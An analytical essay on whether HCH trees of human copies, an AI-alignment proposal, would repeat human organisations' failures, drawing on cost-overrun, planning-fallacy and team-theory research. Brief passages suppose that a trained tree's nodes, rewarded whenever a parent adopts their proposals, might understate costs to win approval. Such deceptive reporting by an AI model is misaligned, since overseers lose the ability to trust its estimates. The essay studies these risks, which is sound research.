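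They inferred deceit from this pattern. They argued that honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true cost, but these estimates fell mostly below it. They also argued that honest optimists would learn from decades of overruns, which forecasters evidently hadn't done. They thought deliberate understatement was a better explanation, because projects that look cheap get approved and forecasters rarely suffer for being wrong. They didn't claim to have conclusively proved that lying was the main cause.

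Flyvbjerg and colleagues also rely on interviews by Martin Wachs, a planning scholar. Planners, engineers and economists who had worked on American public transport forecasts told him that they had had to "cook" their figures to satisfy superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered the cost estimates and raised the passenger numbers for a local politician who was competing for a federal grant. When the project cost more and carried fewer people than forecast, the politician told the press that his staff seemed to have made a big mistake. Wachs's sample was small, and he acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. The interviews establish that some planners lie, but not how much of the 28 percent their lies account for.

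The argument over this study became heated. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, called the choice between error and lie a false dichotomy and attributed overruns to complexity and changes in project scope. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, replied that planners know that scope changes, difficult geology and bad weather happen, but keep underestimating them. They also cited a planner from a later set of interviews, who said that planners often know a budget is too low but find it hard to tell politicians, because high costs reduce the chance of national funding.

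The reply also described delusion and deception as "complementary rather than alternative explanations". That is a weaker position than the 2002 study's, which rejected optimism as a primary cause. The difference matters for HCH because, if honest optimism causes part of the overrun, removing every motive to lie would not remove that part. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, dispute the optimism explanation as well, and contend that the data behind it reflect methodological artefacts.

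A better test of deceit would vary only the reward for a low estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point to one rough comparison. American states receive most highway money by formula, so a road doesn't have to beat a rival project for funding, and road estimates were more accurate than rail estimates. They offered this explanation only as speculation, and rail costs may simply be harder to estimate.

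Defence budgets come closer to such a test. McNicol (2022), in *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs (Revised)*, sorted 156 completed American weapons programmes by how tight funding was when the Pentagon approved their first baseline.

| Fiscal years | Average unit cost growth, approved when budgets were tight | Average unit cost growth, approved when budgets were loose |
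|---|---|---|
| 1965–1986 | 46% | 18% |
| 1987–2009 | 37% | 2% |

Loose budgets were associated with about 23 percentage points less growth in a regression that also controlled for changes in acquisition policy and for funding conditions after approval. High-priority programmes, which get funded ahead of others, had about 16 points less. Neither estimate is very secure (p = 0.07 for both).

McNicol also explains how a manager can arrive at a low estimate. In the last year or so before approval, the weapon's requirements are hard to change, but the manager can still assume a lighter aircraft, higher annual production or more reuse of old software. These assumptions are hard to refute at the time. Senior officials have staff who check them, but in a year when money is tight, the officials' alternatives are to delay programmes, cancel them or accept weaker ones, so a very optimistic baseline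 may look like the least bad choice.

These figures are good evidence that competition for money raises cost growth, but weaker evidence that managers lie. When money is tight, the Pentagon must also choose more strictly among programmes, which raises overruns even if every estimate is honest, as explained below. The table may be better evidence about optimism. Engineers who are optimistic by temperament should be optimistic when money is loose too, yet the costs of programmes approved in the second loose period grew by only 2 percent on average. Unless something offset it, honest optimism added little to that growth. However, those programmes' estimates had gone through about six months of specialist review, which a node's estimate would not.

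Lying to win resources doesn't carry over to ideal HCH or to bounded trees made of exact copies, but it could return in a trained tree. *Explaining cost overruns of large-scale transportation infrastructure projects using a signalling game* (2013) models strategic behaviour as the result of asymmetric information, where the agent who makes the estimate knows something that the principal who relies on it doesn't. Trees have this asymmetry too, since a child who has looked at a subquestion knows more about it than its parent. But the agent must also gain from approval even when the project is a bad idea, and a copy of Hugh doesn't, because he has no career to advance. If training rewards a node whenever a parent adopts its proposal, however, the node is in much the same position as the programme manager.

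Shared goals don't remove one kind of deceit so easily. Some forecasters say they understate costs to save public money, because contractors would spend whatever a realistic budget allowed. Others argue that it's better for people not to know the true cost, because nothing would ever get built if they did. In his Cato Institute article, Flyvbjerg associates this argument with the economist Albert Hirschman. These people may want exactly what their superiors want. Similarly, a copy of Hugh might be sure that his approach is the right one and quote a low figure so that his parent doesn't give up on it. He may well be wrong, since he sees only one branch. This is probably rare, and a parent who knows he would be tempted to do the same can allow for it. But whether it happens depends on Hugh's character as well as on the structure of the tree.

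### Honest optimism

The planning fallacy is the confident belief that one's own project will go as planned, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) studied it by asking 37 psychology students, all close to finishing their honours theses, when they would submit. The students had no budget to win and no organisation around them.

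The students who finished had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the whole group submitted by their best-estimate date. The students had also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those predictions averaged 48.6 days, and more than half of the students missed their own worst-case dates.

In a second experiment, on schoolwork and on chores such as fixing a bicycle, participants who were told that the researchers would check their predictions against the results were just as optimistic as the others. This suggests that the students weren't just trying to sound diligent. On average, participants were 74 percent certain that they would finish their academic projects on time, but they finished 37 percent of them on time.

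A third experiment suggests a reason. Students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71 percent of their remarks were about plans for finishing it, 3 percent about what might go wrong, and 1 percent about problems they had had before. When asked, most could remember being late, but they tended to blame something temporary and unrelated to the next assignment.

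This undermines the 2002 argument that honest forecasters would have learned from their overruns. In a classroom survey, students reported that about two-thirds of their previous projects had finished later than expected, so experience alone evidently doesn't stop people from being optimistic. Buehler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which professional engineers also consistently underestimated how long equipment overhauls at power stations would take. *Backward planning*, a later study of ways to make predictions more realistic, lists evidence from personal, academic and work-related tasks.

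This mechanism can operate in a single person, so Hugh's optimism would carry over to the tree. If he plans by imagining the work going well, so does every copy. Averaging fifty copies' estimates will reduce their random differences but not their shared optimism. The answers will also agree, which could make the parent more confident than it should be.

The size of the students' errors doesn't carry over so easily, because they were predicting dates, which depend on what else a student has to do. In a fourth experiment, every student got the same computer assignment, which took about an hour of work. Students without special instructions expected to finish it in 5.5 days and took 6.8, so they mostly misjudged when they would get round to it. The experiments are good evidence about how people plan. But a node has no other work to delay it, so the 64 percent overrun on the theses is no guide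 to how badly Hugh will misjudge the number of nodes a question needs.

The same experiment tested a remedy. Before predicting, some students described how close to the deadline they usually finished, but this barely helped. Others also had to work out when they would finish if this assignment went the way their assignments usually did, and describe how that could plausibly happen. Their predicted and actual completion times both averaged 7.0 days. A tree could give every node such an instruction with little extra effort.

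However, it would not make the individual estimates more accurate. Predictions were off by about 1.9 days in the group that connected its past to the task and by 1.8 days in the group with no instructions. The remedy made some students too pessimistic, and their errors balanced those of the students who were still too optimistic. That can be good enough for a total budget, because errors in opposite directions cancel when a scheduler adds up many branches, but it helps less when a parent has to choose between two approaches.

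Somebody else could also make the estimate. In a fifth experiment, observers predicted when the students from the fourth would finish. Unlike the students, they overestimated, predicting 8.5 days on average, and they paid much more attention to obstacles and past performance. A node could likewise ask a copy that won't do the work. But that copy is still Hugh and can picture exactly how he would do it, so he may not be as cautious as a stranger. He would also remember only how Hugh's own projects went before the copying, and wouldn't know how earlier estimates in the tree turned out unless the scheduler logged the results and showed them to him.

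### Whether splitting the task helps

Decomposing a task in a tree reduces the effect of random errors on the total estimate, but not the effect of optimism. Suppose Hugh splits a job into sixteen equal parts and his estimate for each is typically off by 40 percent in either direction, independently of the others. His total is then typically off by only 10 percent (40 divided by the square root of 16). But if his estimate for every part is 20 percent too low, his total is also 20 percent too low.

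Splitting also changes what the estimate includes. Writing out the parts may remind Hugh of steps he would have forgotten, which raises the estimate. But anything missing from the list counts as zero, and the work of fitting the parts together is easy to leave out because it belongs to none of them. We can't determine by arithmetic which effect is larger.

In a tree, optimism about the number of nodes also compounds, because that number multiplies from level to level. Suppose a question needs three levels below the top, with ten children for every node above the lowest level, so that the full tree has 1,111 nodes. Suppose also that each node, before it splits its question, expects that it and its descendants above the lowest level will need only eight children each. The estimate then depends on the level of the node that makes it.

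| Who makes the estimate | Nodes already in use | Estimated total | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top node, before splitting | 1 | 585 | 47% |
| Its ten children | 11 | 731 | 34% |
| Their hundred children | 111 | 911 | 18% |

An error of one-fifth at each step compounds to an error of nearly half at the top. The error is smaller lower down because the nodes above have by then replaced their guesses with actual counts. Splitting therefore helps in this example, but the best estimate in the table takes a tenth of the work of the whole tree. A parent who wants estimates of that quality for five competing approaches must do half the work of one approach before choosing.

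### Choosing among honest estimates

Even if the instruction works and Hugh's estimates are right on average, their random errors are enough to produce overruns once a parent starts choosing by estimate.

A parent that picks the approach with the lowest estimate will tend to underestimate the work, even if nobody lies or is too optimistic. Suppose there are ten ways to tackle a question, and each would take 100 nodes. The estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 20 nodes. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the estimate the parent picks will average about 69 nodes, although the approach will take 100.

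| Options compared | Average size of the chosen estimate (true cost 100) | Overrun on an estimate of that size | Chance of an overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 89 | 13% | 75% |
| 3 | 83 | 20% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 77 | 30% | 97% |
| 10 | 69 | 45% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 55 | 82% | nearly 100% |

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved that the effect is very general. In their model, every candidate project has an actual and a predicted payoff, and the predictions are right on average across all candidates. Projects with higher predicted payoffs are more likely to be approved, though other considerations can also influence the decision. Among approved projects, the predicted payoff then exceeds the actual payoff on average, because if two projects are equally good, the one with the higher prediction is more likely to be built. Projects whose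 payoffs were underestimated tend not to be built, so those errors go undiscovered.

In making the case for deceit, Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued in 2002, and again in 2018, that honest errors would be more or less evenly spread around zero. The result implies that this holds for all the projects that planners consider, but not for the ones that governments select and build. The table shows that a little selection is enough to make most projects run over. If governments picked the lowest estimate from three options with the same true cost, seven projects in eight would run over, close to the 86 percent in the transport data. This doesn't show that selection caused those overruns, because real alternatives differ in true cost and governments care about more than cost, both of which weaken the effect. Eliasson and Fosgerau themselves think there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception,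 but they deny that anyone can infer it from lopsided errors alone.

They also proved that a stricter threshold for approval makes the bias larger, which complicates the comparison of tight and loose defence budgets. Fewer programmes are approved when money is scarce, so the estimates for those that are should fall further below their true cost on average, even if every manager is honest. High-priority programmes should show less of this effect, because their approval depends less on looking cheap. Deceit would produce the same two differences, and telling the two explanations apart would require knowing what the rejected programmes would have cost.

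The remedy is to discount the winning estimate before relying on it. Let m be the average true cost of options of this kind, y the estimate, τ the standard deviation of the options' true costs and σ the standard deviation of the estimating errors. If both are normally distributed, the best guess at the true cost is

m + w(y − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The weight w is the share of the variation in estimates that reflects real differences between options. In the example with ten equal options there are no real differences, so w is 0 and the best guess is 100 nodes whatever the estimate is. If the numbers of nodes the options really need vary as much as the errors do, each with a standard deviation of 20 nodes, w is one-half. The lowest of ten estimates then averages about 56, and the formula moves it halfway back to 100, giving 78, which is what the chosen option will really need on average.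 Choosing the lowest estimate is still right, since it saves about 22 nodes on average compared with choosing at random, but budgeting only 56 would be a mistake.

The formula works without the number of options, because choosing from more options produces a more extreme estimate, and the formula corrects extreme estimates by more. The value of m has to come from a record of what similar tasks actually required. Reference class forecasting, the method that Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend for projects, is based on the same idea. A tree can use it only if the record is kept somewhere that outlasts the individual nodes.

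Adding the same percentage to every estimate would correct the total budget but wouldn't change which option has the lowest estimate. Discounting can change the choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose m is 100, and a parent has estimates of 70 for an unfamiliar method and 80 for a familiar one. If w is 0.2 for the unfamiliar method and 0.8 for the familiar one, the best guesses are 94 and 84, so the familiar method is the better choice despite its higher original estimate.

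Trees can also use a remedy that would be slow and expensive for a government. The parent can ask a fresh copy to estimate the winning approach without telling it that the approach won. If the new error is independent of the old one, the new estimate is right on average, however many options the parent compared. The lack of shared memory in weak HCH helps here, because the fresh copy can't know about the first estimate unless the parent mentions it.

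But if Hugh underestimated an approach because he misunderstood something about it, a fresh copy of him will misunderstand the same thing. Suppose half of the variance in his errors comes from such misunderstandings, which differ between options but are the same in every copy. In the example with ten equal options, the fresh estimate is then still about 15 percent too low. General optimism lowers the estimates further. If Hugh also underestimates every option by 20 nodes, the first winning estimate averages about 49 nodes instead of 69, and the approach takes about twice as many nodes as he budgeted.

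Selection carries over to every version of HCH, because it requires only noisy estimates and a parent who prefers the better-looking ones. It affects the choice of answers in all versions, and in bounded and trained trees it also distorts the allocation of nodes. If fifty proposed answers are equally good and the parent scores each with some random error, the best-looking one will seem better than it is by about 2.2 standard deviations of that error. The inflated score does harm if the parent passes it up the tree as its confidence, or decides that such a good answer needs no further checking. Otherwise, picking that answer does no harm, since the parent had to pick something. Hugh could easily compare thousands of answers, whereas a ministry compares a handful of routes for a railway, so selection may well be a worse problem in a tree than in the projects where people first noticed it.

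The damage a lucky estimate does depends on whether anyone can still change course when the error is discovered. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) followed 292 Swedish road and rail investments through successive national plans. Costs rose by an average of 28 percent between early and late planning, but by only 7 percent between the final go-ahead and completion. A minority of projects with huge increases accounted for most of the rise during planning. This is roughly what one would expect if early estimates decide which projects enter the plan, although projects also change a good deal during design.

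Sweden has several formal points at which it could drop a project that has become too expensive, but it almost never does. Eliasson considers this lock-in the root of the problem. It leads the country to build the wrong projects, and it rewards anyone who understates a cost early on, since the project will continue even after the estimate is corrected. It also lets landowners and municipalities extract concessions once a project can no longer be stopped.

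A tree has less reason to get locked in, because no copy is embarrassed or voted out when a parent abandons a branch. A bounded tree can still get locked in by using up its budget. A parent that has used 900 of its 1,000 nodes on one approach can't switch to another that needs 300, even if it now sees the mistake. It would do better to give its three most promising approaches 50 nodes each, ask for new estimates based on the results, and only then commit the other 850.

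## Conflicts of interest, and what remains when everyone wants the same thing

A parent in a tree can abandon a failing branch without resistance, because none of the copies working on it has a job to lose. Much of the hope for HCH rests on such differences from human organisations. *Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015) traces organisational failures to people who don't want to act in the organisation's interests or who lack the information to do so. Copies of Hugh all have Hugh's values, which seems to remove the first cause but not the second.

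### What divergent interests do to a project

An inspector hired to check a thousand welds can check two hundred and sign for all of them, which saves him days of work and leaves the client with nearly all the risk. A parent in a tree can't observe effort either, since it sees a child's answer but not how the child spent its fifteen minutes. But a copy of Hugh gains very little by skipping work, and he presumably cares about the result as much as his parent does.

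Rewards can also misdirect people who work hard. Organisations mostly reward what they can measure, so employees neglect the rest. In one of Garicano and Rayo's examples, an FBI field agent can either follow leads that help solve his own cases or work with others to find patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot. A solved case is much easier to credit to one person. The FBI's focus on individual cases made it highly decentralised, and Garicano and Rayo think this was crucial to the intelligence failure before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Short-term bonuses cause a similar problem. A manager paid on this year's results will prefer bets that nearly always pay a little and occasionally ruin the firm. Garicano and Rayo give the insurer AIG as an example.

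Suppose moving a wall halfway through construction would cost the contractor 80,000 and is worth 100,000 to the client, but neither knows the other's figure. To protect his margin, the contractor quotes 110,000, hoping the client values the change at more than that, and the client refuses. They lose a joint gain of 20,000, although neither acted foolishly. If they had shared their money, the contractor would have quoted his true cost and the client would have accepted.

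Rivalry between groups inside an organisation can block changes that would benefit the whole. Garicano and Rayo use this rivalry to explain why airlines failed to develop low-cost subsidiaries and why the New York Stock Exchange couldn't introduce electronic trading. Subordinates may also hide trouble from a boss, sometimes to protect him, since people are less likely to blame him for something he didn't know. Ideal HCH gives little reason for either behaviour, because no group of nodes lasts beyond the question it is answering and nobody will later investigate what Hugh knew.

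We can't use these cases to estimate how common each mechanism is, because Garicano and Rayo selected famous failures and describe them as parables rather than direct evidence of causes. Better motives might not have prevented all of these failures. An FBI agent who cared only about preventing attacks would still not know that an odd lead on his desk matched one in another office.

### Would shared values and free labour be enough?

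Wei Dai, a writer on alignment and decision theory, has argued that people who judge HCH by human institutions overlook that real workers, unlike those in HCH, have different values and are expensive. He says that economic theories of why firms exist and where markets go wrong all depend on participants having different interests, so most of the inefficiencies in those theories would disappear if everyone wanted the same thing. Dai is sceptical of HCH himself, but he wanted to know why shared values and unlimited free labour would not overcome the problems of real organisations.

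John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and the main critic in this exchange, replied that most of the startups he had worked at had about 20 people, who generally seemed to share the company's goals and weren't trying to claim undue credit. They still had plenty of coordination problems. He thinks most people in large bureaucracies are also decent and trying to help. In his view, the main obstacle is that people rarely find good ways to split a problem that nobody has split before. It is also hard to tell who has done good work on a subject without already knowing something about it.

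This evidence is more relevant to shared values than to unlimited labour. A startup with 20 employees can't assign fifty people to check one decision, and its employees don't share one another's memories. Wentworth also accepts that people in such companies reflexively distort credit a little. His experience makes it hard to believe that goodwill alone removes coordination problems, but it doesn't show how much damage those problems do, or how much of it would remain if there were unlimited labour for checking.

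### Prices and credit among people who agree

Economists usually treat prices and credit as ways to motivate people, but Wentworth thinks the information they carry matters at least as much. If a project fails, someone has to work out which of its hundred decisions was at fault before anyone can improve, even if no one will be punished.

Another participant gave an example from a shared house early in the covid pandemic. The housemates had spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They replaced most of these negotiations with a charge. Everyone could do as they liked, but had to estimate the infection risk they had taken and pay the house one dollar per "microcovid", a small unit of risk. The charge saved a great deal of negotiation even though the housemates trusted each other to report honestly.

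The housemates in this example don't want exactly the same thing. Each cares more about seeing his own friends than about the others seeing theirs, so the charge also compensated people for a conflict of interest. A bounded tree gives an example without that conflict. Suppose a hundred branches could use extra nodes and the scheduler has a thousand to spare. Every copy wants the nodes to go where they do the most good, but none of them knows how useful the nodes would be elsewhere. The scheduler can announce that a branch should take another node only if it expects the node to raise its chance of a correct answer by at least 2 percentage points. If the requests exceed a thousand, the scheduler raises the threshold to 3. The threshold works like a price, and it is useful even though no copy has a reason to lie.

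Wentworth suspected that economics had neglected the use of prices among people with the same goals, because economists motivate prices by assuming that goals differ. But Groves and Radner's *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (1972) had already examined how efficiently "price" and "demand" messages convey information within a group that has a common goal. Dai agreed that prices help people who trust each other, but added that when interests differ, people also distort the prices, so some worthwhile trades never happen. Working out what others lose by an action is laborious, but he doubted that this matters much to a tree with free labour.

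If he is right, adding coordinators should help. Wentworth replied that most institutions don't spend the largest part of their budget on coordinators, which suggests that each additional one helps much less than the one before. But he noticed a weakness in his argument. Managers usually decide how many coordinators to hire, and they may hire too few because coordinators would compete with them for influence. This conflict of interest would disappear among copies.

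A model by Geanakoplos and Milgrom supports Dai on this point. In their hierarchy, managers add information to each decision, but each manager can study only so much. Garicano and Prat (2011) report in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* that the best number of managers in this model falls as their wage rises. The number is also low when managers are unproductive, because they aren't worth their wages, and when they are very able, because a few are enough. A tree pays no wages, so it can use managers who each contribute very little. But the model assumes that whatever a manager learns improves the decision, and Wentworth doubts this when the manager can't tell good work from bad.

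### Protocols and checking

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, is more hopeful about trees than Wentworth. He expects identical agents to have less politics, and he thinks they can use much better protocols, or agreed procedures for asking, answering and checking. If a company wants 10,000 employees to follow an elaborate procedure that takes 40 hours to learn, it needs 400,000 hours of training. Hugh can take the course once, before anyone copies him, and every copy will know the procedure.

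Wentworth accepted this point, but said that if it is what makes HCH better than existing institutions, proposals should make it central and researchers should test it on people now. Shah thought a group of copies of himself would do far better than he would alone, provided they had time to get familiar with a protocol and adapt it. Nodes in weak HCH have no such time, so whoever sets up the tree has to refine the protocol in trial runs and teach Hugh the result before the real question arrives. In a trained tree, training could replace some of this preparation.

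Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about the effect of size. If each agent can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification and distillation approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, and Shah thinks a bureaucracy that large could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth observed that bureaucracies' problems seem to get worse with size, and wanted a reason to expect the trend to reverse.

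Joe Collman, a third alignment researcher, argued that bureaucracies are a poor guide to HCH because HCH doesn't need to be efficient. It could devote more than 99 percent of its effort to robustness, with many teams trying different approaches and criticising each other's work. He wasn't sure what kinds of problem HCH could solve. But with a careful and capable person as Hugh, or a hand-picked team, Collman saw no strong reason to expect HCH to give a wrong answer rather than report that it couldn't solve the problem.

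That argument is strong for ideal HCH but much weaker for a bounded tree. Ought's example of a tree with two layers of helpers has 10,101 nodes. If 99 percent of them check and criticise, 101 are left for the work itself, as many as in a tree with one layer of helpers. Collman similarly said that trained systems can't support such elaborate structures, and thought the comparison with bureaucracies applies better to them.

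Wentworth replied that some failures don't come from a lack of effort. If Hugh can't distinguish real expertise from an impressive fake, he probably can't identify someone who can. If he states the top-level question badly, the copies have nothing else to check it against. A tree will spend 99 percent of its effort on robustness only if Hugh decides to do that and knows how to make the effort useful. Wentworth complained that defenders of HCH meet each objection by adding something the humans could do about it, which amounts to a long unwritten list of things the humans have to get right.

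Collman agreed that such a list exists, and said this is why the scheme includes a human. He was fairly confident that a hand-picked team, given a couple of weeks and an HCH tree, would find whatever was needed. Wentworth thought this was close to the crux. If the team can't list the necessary precautions beforehand, watching the tree work won't reveal which ones are missing, because a tree that overlooks a crucial question looks the same from outside as one that doesn't.

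### A team with one payoff

Dai asked for a theory or model showing that trees would have coordination problems without conflicting interests. Economists have had one since the 1950s, when Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner began to develop the theory of teams. A team, in their sense, is a group whose members share one payoff but have different information. In the version that Garicano and Prat set out, the world is in some state x, and member i receives a signal yᵢ that depends on x. The member then chooses an action by a rule αᵢ, which says what to do for each signal. The problem is to choose the rules that give the highest average value of

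ω(x, α₁(y₁), …, αₙ(yₙ)),

where ω is the payoff that all members share. No member can gain by deceiving another, because there is nothing to gain that the others don't also gain.

Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, analysed a team whose managers each control one resource. In a small version with invented numbers, one manager has bicycle frames and the other has sets of wheels. Each is equally likely to have 4 or 10, and neither knows the other's stock. A finished bicycle is worth 100. A frame or a set of wheels sold separately is worth 30, but anything sent to the bicycle factory and not used there is worthless. Both managers must decide how many to send before learning anything more.

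| Frames | Wheel sets | Value if both managers know both numbers | Value if each sends everything | Value if each sends 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 760 |
| 10 | 4 | 580 | 400 | 580 |
| 4 | 10 | 580 | 400 | 580 |
| 4 | 4 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Average | | 640 | 550 | 580 |

Without talking, the two managers do best by sending 4 each, and they earn about 9 percent less than they could have with full information, even though both are honest, want the same thing and follow the best available rule. Arrow proved that in his model the best rule is always for every manager to send the whole stock up to the same fixed limit.

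So removing conflicts of interest doesn't remove all the losses. The theory that Dai asked for exists, but his description of economics leaves it out. Many economic models become trivial once everyone wants the same thing, partly because their designers left out the time and effort that reading, writing and thinking take. Garicano and Prat call the research on these demands the less developed of two strands in the field.

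But the example is also fairly encouraging for HCH. If each manager sends the other a single number, the whole loss disappears. In weak HCH, where siblings can't talk, a parent can ask one child how many frames there are and another how many wheels, then tell both managers how much to send. This takes an extra round of questions, which is no drawback in the ideal case. However, the parent has to know that the stocks matter. That is obvious with bicycles, but much less obvious when two branches of a research question depend on each other in a way nobody has noticed.

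When team members share the same interests, giving one of them more accurate information can't lower the team's best average payoff, because that member can always act as before. Among rivals, it can leave everybody worse off. This supports Collman's view that a tree can only gain from extra checks, provided that Hugh uses their results as well as possible. The theorem assumes he does, but a parent with fifteen minutes may well decide better with five reports than with a hundred.

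### How hard it is to plan for a team

Even if all the members are willing, someone has to work out what each of them should do. Suppose two workers each receive one of 20 possible messages and choose between two actions. A planner who sees both messages can take each of the 400 possible pairs separately and compare the four combinations of actions, for a total of 1,600 combinations.

The planner's problem is harder if each worker sees only his own message, because what he does on receiving message 7 has to suit all twenty messages the other might have received. The planner has to compare complete rules, which specify what a worker does for every message. Each worker has 2²⁰ possible rules, about a million, so there are about a trillion pairs. If a worker instead receives ten yes-or-no messages in a row, he could have seen any of 1,024 sequences by the end, and for his last decision alone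 he has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with more than 300 digits.

Counts like these show that trying every plan is hopeless in general, but a particular team may still plan well. Arrow notes that team problems are usually hard because one must choose whole functions rather than just numbers, but his own problem has a convenient structure that lets him reduce it to choosing a single number, the limit on what each manager sends. A plan can also be good without being the best. Hugh would be content with a protocol that answers his question correctly, even if another would do so with half as many nodes. So a proof that no fast method can solve the hardest team problems would be very weak evidence about the questions people want to ask a tree.

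Willing members can also get stuck with a worse plan than necessary. If spare parts in the bicycle example are worth 20 instead of 30, the managers earn an average of 550 when both send everything and 520 when both send only 4. But if both are sending only 4 and one manager alone switches to sending everything, the average falls to 460, because his extra frames or wheels go unmatched. Sending only 4 is then each manager's best response to the other, even though together they earn 30 less than they could.

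Copies have an advantage here. If both managers are Hugh and have the same instructions, each can expect the other to reason as he does and reach the same conclusion, so they are comparing 550 with 520, not 520 with 460. Two strangers with the same goal would have to agree on a rule first. The advantage shrinks as the copies' questions diverge, because a copy working on wheels may not know that anyone is working on frames.

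Whether a bigger team does worse also depends on what its members need from each other. *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (Arrow and Radner, 1979) studies an arrangement in which a resource manager with full information allocates supplies, while the managers of many separate processes know only their own circumstances. The scheduler in a bounded tree plays a similar role. Suppose each of 100 branches will independently need either 4 or 10 extra nodes, with equal probability. If every branch keeps its own reserve, they need 1,000 nodes in total to be safe. A scheduler with one common reserve can expect to need 700, give or take about 30, so 760 will nearly always be enough. Having more branches makes this allocation problem easier, but it doesn't help two branches whose answers have to fit together, and it creates more pairs that might not fit.

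Garicano and Prat report a result by Jacques Crémer about how to divide an organization. If each division can adjust freely within itself but has to settle its dealings with others in advance, the best grouping makes those dealings as predictable as possible. By the same reasoning, Hugh should split a question where he already knows what each part will need from the others, and keep parts together when he can't predict this. Some tasks have no such place to split, even when everyone wants the same thing.

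### When every child is honest and the parent is misled

Groups can also fail because their members report conclusions without the evidence behind them. In what psychologists call a hidden profile, everyone knows the facts in favour of one option, while the facts in favour of another are scattered among the members. A tree easily produces hidden profiles because the copies share what Hugh knew at the start but not what each of them discovers.

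Suppose Hugh initially thinks explanation A is four times as likely as explanation B. He asks ten children to investigate, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that is twice as likely if B is true. After updating correctly, each child thinks A is twice as likely as B and answers "probably A". The parent sees ten answers for A. If he combined the evidence, the odds would be 4 to 1,024, or 256 to 1 in favour of B.

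No child has lied, competed or made a mistake. Adding more children makes the problem worse, because their agreement looks more impressive while the evidence for B keeps growing. A protocol can remedy this by asking children for their evidence as well as their verdict, an instruction that is easy to add.

Hugh has an extra remedy that a human manager usually lacks. Since every child started with the same opinion as he did, he can infer from an answer of "A, by two to one" that the child found evidence for B. A manager with ten strangers would first have to ask what each had believed beforehand. But this inference works only if the ten children's evidence is independent. If they all read the same misleading document, Hugh would count it ten times.

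### Merged teams in the laboratory

Field evidence can rarely separate the effects of conflicting interests from those of poor communication, because real organisations have both. Laboratory experiments come closer to separating them. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer (2003) had subjects in small "firms" find their own ways to describe pictures. Each firm developed a culture that was largely a private language. When two firms were merged, performance fell. The subjects had expected the merged firm to do better than it did, and they blamed members of the other firm rather than the difficulties of combining conflicting cultures.

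Weber and Camerer attribute the fall to conflicting cultures, so their experiment supports Wentworth's claim that coordination can break down without conflicting interests. The experiment is less relevant to HCH, because copies of Hugh have never worked in separate firms and start with the same words, abbreviations and unstated assumptions.

A model by Garicano and Rayo illustrates the value of a common code. Two people can either each do a private project, worth between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely, or work together on a joint task worth 1. Each person knows only the value of their own project. The joint task is better when the private projects are worth less than 1 in total. Without communicating, the pair can earn 1 on average, and with full information they could earn about 1.17. If each may say one word, "high" for a project worth more than two-thirds and "low" otherwise,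 they recover nearly 90 percent of the difference.

But if one of them takes "high" to mean "low" and neither realises it, they never manage to work together, although each of them sometimes tries. A misunderstanding of this kind killed people in 1994, when American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over Iraq. The air force and the army surely both wanted to avoid shooting at their own side, but they used the same acronyms for different no-fly zones and hadn't shared the codes by which aircraft identify themselves.

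Copies of Hugh start with a shared vocabulary, a great advantage over the air force and the army, but they can lose it. In strong HCH, two branches that exchange messages for a long time may each develop their own shorthand, and a node that receives text from both then faces the same problem as a merged firm. A shared file of definitions would help. Garicano and Rayo describe how the makers of the B-2 bomber created one that defined parts and set rules for modelling them. It allowed designers from several companies to work on the aircraft together, whereas earlier projects had needed nearly all the designers to come from one firm.

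The subjects' habit of blaming the other firm would cause more trouble in a tree. A parent who blames the child for a useless answer will put the same question to a fresh copy. If the fault was in the question, the next copy will probably misread it in the same way. To avoid this, Hugh has to be willing to suspect his own wording, and people differ in how willing they are to do that.

Feiler and Camerer (2010), in *Code Creation in Endogenous Merger Experiments*, tested whether people foresee the trouble merging causes. After groups had created a code for describing pictures, subjects bid the extra payment they would want for joining a merged group, and the two lowest bidders joined. Subjects as a whole judged the cost of merging fairly accurately, but those who joined were too optimistic. The same selection effect makes the lowest of several honest cost estimates too low. It would also affect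 a parent who picks the split of a question that they expect to be easiest to put back together.

The theory of teams also covers when a team's members should be identical. Garicano and Prat report Prat's result that a team should be uniform if its members' actions are complements, meaning each action is worth more when the others match it, and mixed if the actions are substitutes. Two people who have agreed to meet without naming a place do best if they would both guess the same café, even a bad one, while two people looking for a lost key should search different rooms. A tree of copies is therefore well suited to work whose parts have to match, and less suited to searching for an idea that Hugh wouldn't normally have.

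### Whether copies would cooperate

All of this assumes that copies of Hugh want the same thing, but two people with identical characters can have different goals. If Hugh wants his own answer to win, then fifty copies of Hugh each want a different answer to win, because each copy applies the desire to himself. The copies share only Hugh's wishes about the world, such as wanting the question to be answered correctly.

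A copy in ideal HCH has very little to gain by pursuing private wishes, because he can't be promoted or paid and stops existing once he has answered. It is hard to say what he would want for himself in that position, or whether he would stay interested in finding the remainder of 3⁵ − 3. Wentworth thought that most of the copies in a tree of himself would politely refuse to take part. He also expects that most people believe a bureaucracy of their own copies would work better than existing bureaucracies, and that most who believe this are wrong.

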